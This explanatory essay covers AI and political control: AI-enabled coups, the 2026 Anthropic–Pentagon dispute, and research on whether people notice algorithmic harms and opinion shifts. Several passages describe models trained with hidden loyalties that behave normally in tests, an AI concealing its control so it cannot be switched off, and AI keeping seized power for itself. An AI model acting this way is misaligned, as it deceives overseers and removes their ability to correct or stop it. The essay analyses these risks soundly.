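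Unlike the weather, AI purchases were a choice, so the prefectures that bought more AI might have been better run or unusually repressive, and had fewer protests anyway. Beraja and colleagues tested this by looking at AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools, and found no clear effect on unrest. This result strengthens the case that facial recognition itself reduced protests, but the estimates for the two kinds of AI are imprecise enough that the difference between them could be due to chance. The study gives good but not conclusive evidence that facial recognition suppresses protest. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

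They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of new recruits had desk jobs. So AI was already replacing some patrol officers, who can choose to ignore what they see. The effects may reach other countries, because companies that won these AI contracts after unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting.

These data end in 2020, when police AI mostly recognised faces. Language models can also read what people write. If 50 million people each send 20 messages a day, and an officer can read 2,000, a government would need half a million officers to read them all. Few governments could afford that, but software could do the reading, with a small staff to follow up the results. In February 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that it had banned accounts, probably based in China, whose users described an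 AI tool for monitoring social media. They said it sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. The users wanted to sell the tool, and their descriptions don't show how well it worked. Nobody has published a study of language models and protest as careful as the one on facial recognition.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, take the argument much further. They think that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. The likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Their argument concerns AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. It depends on four premises:

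1. Rulers, including dictators, now need many people to cooperate with them.
2. AI will be able to replace most of those people.
3. A few people will be able to make the AI serve them instead of the public or the law.
4. Nobody else will be able to stop them in time.

History supports the first premise well, and the second is coming true unevenly. Most of the report is about the third, and Davidson and colleagues describe several ways it could come true.

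A head of state could openly insist that the AI systems in the army and civil service obey him personally. American soldiers swear an oath to the constitution and learn that they must disobey a plainly illegal order. AI systems have no such duty unless somebody builds it in, and a president could order officials to leave it out.

An AI company's leader could do something similar in secret by having engineers train a model to behave normally in every test but help that leader when needed. If the company then used this model to build its successors, the model could pass its hidden loyalty on to them. Customers, including the army, might install these systems without knowing about the loyalty.

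The last route is exclusive access to a better model, which doesn't require the software to be disloyal. A company usually has a new model for some time before the public does. If that model were far better than anyone else's, the few people with access could use it to plan, persuade and attack computer networks while everybody else had only older models.

Davidson and colleagues want companies to check their models for secret loyalties and share their best models with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. These precautions are sensible, but a head of state who wanted personal control would be in charge of the government's part of them.

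### What would stand in a plotter's way

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. A plotter has to defeat everyone else with power, and those rivals would have AI too. Several companies build leading models, and a country has courts, regional governments and rival generals, as well as foreign enemies who might interfere. Competition between AI companies is a good defence against a coup by one of them, but a much weaker defence against a coup by a president, because every company may want the same government contracts and accept the same terms to get them.

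Exclusive access is also temporary. A company that is six months ahead has only six months to prepare in secret, which is too little time for factories to build an army of robots. The plotters might hack existing weapons, but most weapons still need people to load, fuel and repair them. However, if AI makes AI research much faster, a six-month lead could mean a far larger gap in ability than it does now. The need for physical force makes a sudden coup by an AI company unlikely for the next few years, but this protection will weaken as armies automate.

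A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who seized a country with AI would have few people left to keep the AI in check. An AI with its own aims could then keep the power for itself. That risk should frighten a cautious plotter, but not everyone who attempts a coup is cautious.

Laws can do much more against a coup while a government is still deciding how to build its AI systems than after the coup has succeeded. A legislature could require military AI to reject illegal orders, keep records that the government can't erase, and obey only when several officials agree. Such systems might make coups less common, since most coups begin when officers disobey a lawful government. Whether AI makes seizing power easier or harder therefore depends heavily on who sets the limits on its use.

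### The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

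In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label under a law that Congress had passed to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems.

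Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. But Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows surveillance that lawmakers didn't foresee when they wrote the current rules. For instance, police can lawfully watch a public street, but they have never had enough staff to follow everyone who walks down it.

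The Pentagon replied that a supplier must not have a veto over military operations. It has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time to ask for exceptions. Writing for a conservative think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supports the Pentagon and argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system creates too much uncertainty.

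The Pentagon is right that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But a standard of "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and surveillance law dates from a time when watching everyone was impractical.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She pointed out that Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" on a new contract the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case under a different law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority left it to the president and the Secretary of War to balance the risks. The judges also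 noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

Even if Anthropic wins, it can't set limits for the Pentagon. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many others. One of them is OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff in March that they "don't get to weigh in" on whether particular military operations are right, according to a transcript quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*. Like the Chinese general, Anthropic refused, and the government looked for somebody who wouldn't. But the government didn't find Anthropic easy to replace. According to news reports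 that Lin cited, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April, during the dispute.

Anthropic's limits were also weaker than they sound, because they existed only in a contract and the company couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or switch Claude off. In its memo, the Pentagon raised the opposite fear, that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", similar to the hidden loyalties Davidson and colleagues describe. Lin found no evidence of this, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Still, a loyalty trained into a model before delivery would work without remote access, so the buyer would have to find it by testing.

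Congress could set limits that bind every supplier and the Pentagon. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require people to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and shut them down. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and that it is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals. A bill from October would add reporting requirements, but its guidance for large AI contractors would be voluntary (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

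Keeping a person involved in each strike is a useful rule, but it preserves only a little of the protection that came from needing many people to cooperate. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) describes a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike, as only a partial answer. One reason is that fewer people are in a position to refuse. If each person involved in an illegal operation has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it, independently of the others, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one person will do so in an operation that needs 100 people. With three people, the chance is 6 per cent.

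### Democracies and dictatorships

People in democracies have more to lose, because an election removes a government only if officials, police and soldiers accept the result. They usually do, and nobody notices that they had a choice. A president who tried to stay in office after losing would need many of them to break the law for him. He would need far fewer if the AI systems that ran the ministries and guarded the capital were under his personal control. He could reach that point gradually, through ordinary purchases and staff cuts, without the secrecy or technical lead that a sudden coup would require.

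The claim that people would notice no difference is more convincing for those who already live under authoritarian rule. They can't vote their rulers out, and the police may already watch them. A shopkeeper in a Chinese city who never protests might find that facial recognition changes nothing in her life.

Even so, people under authoritarian governments rely on gaps in the government's control. After the North Korean famine of the 1990s, many families survived by trading in informal markets, and they often had to bribe officials to leave them alone. An automated system that recorded every sale and couldn't be bribed could have closed those markets. The unrest that Beraja and colleagues counted also includes demands for material aid, and people who can't gather to ask for help are less likely to get it.

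The greatest loss might be the chance that the regime will end. If a dictatorship has a 4 per cent chance of falling each year, a 20-year-old has a 71 per cent chance of seeing it fall by the age of 50. If AI halves the yearly chance to 2 per cent, hers drops to 45 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and another dictatorship often replaces the one that falls. But a change of just two percentage points in the yearly chance could decide how millions of people spend most of their lives.

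## Whether people would notice AI control

People notice AI control only if somebody sees that an outcome has changed, traces the change to an AI system, and finds out that it is happening to other people too. Some changes are easier to see than others. Nobody can feel a dictatorship's yearly chance of collapse drop from 4 per cent to 2, but a refused injection or a bill for a debt that doesn't exist is much harder to miss. Even then, people who see only the change may put it down to bad luck. If they know that software made the decision, they can challenge it, but it usually takes many similar cases to show that the software itself is at fault.

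### Seeing that something has changed

People notice sudden losses most easily. A pensioner whose payment stops knows within days. Something that never arrived is much harder to notice. If a screening program rejects a job application, the applicant may know only that the employer didn't reply, and employers ignored many applications before they had such programs.

Small changes are also hard to see because people compare this year with last year, not with what this year would have been like without the software. A tenant who paid $1,500 a month in 2019 couldn't tell that about $25 of the rent came from landlords following the same pricing software, which is the average that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate.

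Still, many people say they have noticed a change. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* reports a survey of 1,741 American voters in February 2026. In it, 58 per cent said AI had made their lives "noticeably different" from a few years earlier, and 34 per cent said it hadn't significantly altered their daily experience. On its face, this is good evidence that people would notice AI control.

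What the voters' answers show depends on which AI they had in mind. In the same month, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center and asked which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. Other common answers included images and videos, computers in general, and search engines. None of the common answers they describe was software that decides claims, sets rents or screens job applicants. So the 58 per cent were probably thinking mostly of AI they use themselves or read about in the news, and their answers are a poor guide to whether they would notice AI that an insurer or landlord uses on them.

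### Tracing the change to an AI system

People know much less about AI in government offices than about AI in the news. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 people in the United Kingdom, in which 93 per cent had heard of driverless cars and 90 per cent had heard of police facial recognition, but only 18 per cent knew that AI is used to assess welfare claims. The full report, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), points out that software for assessing benefits, loans and cancer risk is already in use but gets less public attention than facial recognition.

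If software wrongly stopped benefits for 1,000 people who knew no more about AI than the general public, about 180 would have heard that benefits offices use it. The other 820 would probably blame a rule, an official or themselves. But 180 people are more than enough to start a campaign. So when losses are large and obvious, most people's ignorance is more likely to delay discovery than to prevent it.

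Greater familiarity with AI doesn't seem to help people notice it much. Gottfried and colleagues found that 96 per cent of Americans know at least a little about AI, and nearly four in ten think they interact with it at least several times a day. These answers can't include interactions people didn't know about. Even though the AI summaries above search results are in plain view, 10 per cent didn't know whether they had ever read one.

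Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and scored 48 per cent on average, about the same as guessing. People who used AI every day scored 49 per cent, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics. The exact figures may be off because the participants came from online panels, not a random sample. But it isn't surprising that daily users scored no better, because using a chatbot teaches people little about how an employer's software ranks them.

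In the same survey, 76 per cent said employers should tell workers and applicants when AI evaluates them, and just as many wanted companies to tell customers when AI makes decisions about them. Fewer than 6 per cent disagreed. A notice on a refusal letter would make the decision much easier to trace, but the letter would also have to explain what the AI did. In the WISeR pilot, software, company clinicians and a payment rule that rewards refusals all affected the outcome, and even researchers with medical records couldn't separate their effects.

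In their December 2025 essay *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI has entered democratic government "largely without our notice or consent". They give examples from all three branches. Private insurers use algorithms to approve or refuse care for people on Medicare. A Colombian judge used AI to help make a ruling in 2023, and in 2024 an American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, began consulting it about the plain meaning of words. One in five staff members in American state legislatures reported using AI, and another two in five were considering it.

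Judges may not have to disclose that AI helped with a ruling, so the known cases are probably a small share of the total. Schneier and Sanders also mention the first law written entirely by AI, a 2023 city ordinance about stolen water meters in Porto Alegre, Brazil. The councillors who voted for it learned that ChatGPT had written it only because the colleague who proposed it told them afterwards. Residents were even less likely to notice from the text.

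But most of these examples show people using AI for advice, and nobody knows how many rulings or laws came out differently because of it. If a judge would have read the statute the same way with a dictionary, the public has failed to notice a new tool, but the outcome hasn't changed. WISeR, one of the essay's main examples, also fits the argument badly, because Medicare officials announced it in advance and critics were calling it a bounty on refusing care before anyone had been refused. Schneier and Sanders's argument is stronger for uses of AI that no law requires anyone to announce.

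### Writing assistants that favour one side

Influence on people's opinions is even harder to notice. People get a letter when their benefits are cut, but a new opinion feels like the result of their own thinking.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them an AI writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected what people wrote, according to 500 independent judges, and what they said they believed in a survey afterwards. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants noticed neither the assistant's bias nor its effect on them.

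Several of the same researchers published two more experiments in Science Advances in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed. The suggestions all favoured testing, and people could accept one by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but had no assistant.

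People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The assistant had more effect than the list of arguments, so new information can't explain the whole shift. Opinions also shifted among the people who had the assistant but never accepted a suggestion, about 30 per cent of that group.

The second experiment, with 1,097 participants, tested whether a warning would reduce the assistant's influence. The researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They told some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased, and told others straight afterwards. In both groups, opinions moved towards the assistant's side about as much as they did without a warning.

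Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with AI spend less time recalling their own ideas and more time judging and building on the AI's. That could be why the views of people who rejected every suggestion still shifted, since they had to think about each one to reject it. But the experiments in Science Advances weren't designed to find the mechanism, and Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led them, lists several other theories that would fit, including that people may infer what they believe from what they have just written.

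These results are strong evidence about whether people notice, but weaker evidence about how much it matters. The researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided, and a commercial product might lean much less. They also measured opinions soon after the writing task, so the shift could fade within weeks. Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. That is about 0.3 per cent of the votes cast there in 2024, so the figure is reasonable, but nobody has shown that a half-point shift in opinion on standardised testing changes anyone's vote.

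People sometimes notice how AI has changed their writing and accept the changes anyway. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without AI. A separate group of 11,091 readers judged the writers without knowing which paragraphs were written with AI. Writers came across as more opinionated, more competent and more privileged when they used AI. They objected to many of these changes but still preferred the AI version, even after the researchers pointed the changes out. When the researchers trained a system to distort less, writers were less willing to accept its text.

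In a further test with 8,798 readers, the more the AI distorted a writer's views, the more it persuaded people. So people might learn from a warning label that AI had altered an argument and still not want to change it back.

### Social media feeds

Social media companies decide which posts billions of people see first, and researchers can now test the effects of changing that order. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model, which picked out posts hostile to the other party or to democratic rules. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for one group and added more of them for another.

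Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about 2 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became about 2.5 degrees colder. Afterwards, 74.2 per cent said the extension had made no difference to their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. The 74.2 per cent includes people in the control groups, whose feeds hadn't changed, so it doesn't show how many people failed to notice a real change. But unlike ordinary users, everyone in the study knew they had installed an extension and was asked about its effects.

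Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and much longer test. For six months around the 2024 election, they changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, using five methods meant to reduce hostility. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and nobody knew which version they had. On average, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, so they may have faintly noticed the change.

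People wouldn't notice a change of 1.5 degrees in their own attitudes, and even a researcher would struggle to detect it. Stray and colleagues' main measure of hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb (16 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations), a simple comparison of two groups would need about 22,000 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change that small. Stray and colleagues needed fewer partly because they had also surveyed people before changing their feeds.

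Hostility between the American parties has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the new rankings undid roughly two and a half years of that rise. An effect this small may not matter much for one person, but a platform can apply a new ranking to all its users at once and keep it indefinitely. The platform wouldn't necessarily lose business, since with the new rankings people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X.

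X's feed algorithm had political effects that were hard to reverse. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied 4,965 American users for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each person to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. The experiment tested the effects of turning an algorithm on or off, but not whether people notice one, because participants knew which feed they had.

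Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 41 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed took a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 per cent of those who kept the chronological one. Those who switched also gave more priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, but their party loyalty and dislike of the other party didn't change. When people who were used to the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one, none of these attitudes changed significantly.

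The likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. An earlier experiment switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election and found no political effects, which many people found reassuring. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of test can find no effect even when the algorithm has already changed people's views. But Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms may simply have had less effect than X's.

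### Conversations people rate highly

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper written partly by Anthropic employees, gives a reason to doubt that companies could rely on customers to tell them when an AI is leading people astray. The researchers studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using software that kept the conversations private.

A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then gave each remaining conversation a rating of none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three risks: that Claude would distort the user's picture of reality, make moral judgements for the user, or take over personal decisions. In a severe case of distorting reality, Claude might confirm a user's belief that neighbours and intelligence agencies were plotting against them. In a severe case of taking over decisions,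 a user might ask Claude what to do about nearly everything and follow its instructions.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those about software.

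The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which the user had visibly come to believe something false. Ratings were much lower when there were signs, often the user's own statements, that the user had acted against their values. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users mostly didn't notice when they believed something false, although they could tell when the words they had sent weren't their own.

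The percentages look more precise than the classification behind them. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of the test cases, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" rating counted as agreeing with a "severe" one. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they usually couldn't tell whether anyone acted on the advice. The people who rate conversations may also not be typical users. Even so, the ratings are good evidence that a company could make its customers happier but less well informed, and that its figures would show only that they were happier.

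Claude mostly agreed with what these users already thought, and many of them asked it to. Nobody was steering them towards a particular view. An owner who wanted to change people's minds would have to steer them towards one, as the writing assistants did, and some users might like that less.

### Finding out that it has happened to others

Someone who has traced a loss to software may still find it hard to learn that it isn't an isolated mistake, even when hundreds of thousands of people are in the same position. Robodebt's 433,000 victims were about 1.7 per cent of Australians. If a victim had asked ten random people, there was about a 16 per cent chance that at least one of them was another victim. People on benefits tend to know others on benefits, which raises the chance, but many people keep quiet about a debt, which lowers it. The online campaign Not My Debt helped by letting strangers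 compare their letters.

People have a harder time comparing results when everyone gets a different one. Uber's algorithm sets each driver's pay trip by trip, so two drivers with different earnings can't tell whether the algorithm, the weather or their choice of streets caused the difference. It took records from 258 drivers to show that average pay had fallen.

The cases described earlier came to light at very different speeds.

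| Case | Start | First public exposure | Who exposed it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | By early 2017 | Benefit recipients and journalists | The agency stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, and refunds followed |
| RealPage's rent software | In wide use by 2009 | October 2022 | ProPublica, an investigative news organisation | A court approved limits on its data in May 2026 |
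| Uber's dynamic pricing in Britain | Early 2023 | At once for the hidden fares, 2025 for the measured fall in pay | Drivers, then researchers who pooled their records | None known |
| WISeR | January 2026 | 2025, before it began | Medicare officials announced it, and hospitals and senators publicised the delays | Officials sent warning letters, but the pilot is still running |

RealPage never hid its software and advertised it to landlords for years, but tenants didn't know it might be raising their rent. Renewal forms didn't mention it, and rents were rising everywhere, which was the obvious explanation for an increase. The practice took at least 13 years to become a public controversy. Robodebt, whose victims received letters with a sum of money on them, became a public controversy within about two years.

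WISeR was public from the start because a government agency can't easily change the rules for thousands of doctors in secret. Hospitals were also powerful allies for its patients, because they had money at stake and staff who could count the delays. Nobody has the same incentive to keep records for tenants and drivers. But British drivers had a legal right to their own data, and Binns and colleagues couldn't have done their study without it.

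Change also came slowly after exposure. Robodebt continued for more than two and a half years after journalists reported what was wrong with it, and limits on RealPage came three and a half years after ProPublica's article. People who know what is happening still need a way to put pressure on those responsible, such as a strike, a lawsuit or an election.

### The cases nobody has found

The table includes only cases that somebody exposed, so it can't show how often such cases stay hidden. It probably makes exposure look quicker and more likely than it is. If a company began using harmful software in 2018 and nobody finds out until 2040, no table made today can include that case, so its 22-year delay doesn't count towards the average.

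The known cases are probably also unrepresentative of harmful systems as a whole. Suppose 20 harmful systems send people letters and 80 shift prices by a few per cent. If investigators eventually expose 80 per cent of the systems that send letters but only 10 per cent of those that shift prices, the public will hear about 16 that send letters and 8 that shift prices. Two-thirds of the known cases would then involve letters, even though the systems that shift prices did four-fifths of the harm (assuming that each system did the same amount).

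This doesn't prove that hidden harm is common, because harmless systems stay out of the news too. Finding out would require examining systems that nobody has complained about. Auditors could compare the decisions of a random sample of the programs that governments and large companies use with those of trained staff. We would learn far more from this about how much AI has already changed society than from another investigation of a known disaster.

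An AI pursuing its own aims might also deliberately conceal its control. Most organisations in the table weren't trying hard to hide what they did, and some advertised it. But an AI that expected people to switch it off if they objected would have a reason to keep their lives much the same until they could no longer switch it off. Testing such a system in advance may not help enough, because AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes their ordinary behaviour harder to predict. There is no record of this happening in any society, and the evidence on companies and governments can neither confirm nor rule out the possibility.

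### Which changes people would see, and when

If AI control took away people's income, medical treatment or homes, they would notice the loss at once, even if they didn't understand the technology. If half the households in a town were affected, the harm would be obvious without a survey. People might blame the wrong cause for a year or two, or much longer if a recession seemed the obvious explanation. They would notice armed force just as easily, though under a dictatorship they might be afraid to say so.

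Changes of a few per cent in rents, wages or refusals would probably show up only in statistics. Detecting them requires records from before the change and a group of people it didn't affect. Calder-Wang and Kim could measure the effect of rent software because most landlords didn't use it. If every landlord had used it, there would have been no other buildings for comparison. Governments can also stop collecting the figures, as the US Department of Agriculture has done with its survey of food insecurity. An AI system that also controlled the statistics could hide such changes completely.

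People might never discover that AI had gradually changed what they believe. Researchers could detect such changes in the experiments on writing assistants and feeds because they had a control group for comparison. If nearly everyone writes with the help of a few similar models that lean the same way, there is no control group, and old surveys are the only record of people's earlier opinions. Historians might later see that public opinion had changed, but they would have trouble proving that AI was the reason, because opinion has always changed.

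People could also lose power without seeing any change in their lives. Suppose one person controls the software that runs a country's police and ministries, and is content for now to leave everything as it is. Benefits arrive on time, rents are stable and elections go ahead. Citizens would not find out that they could no longer remove their government until they voted it out and it stayed in office.
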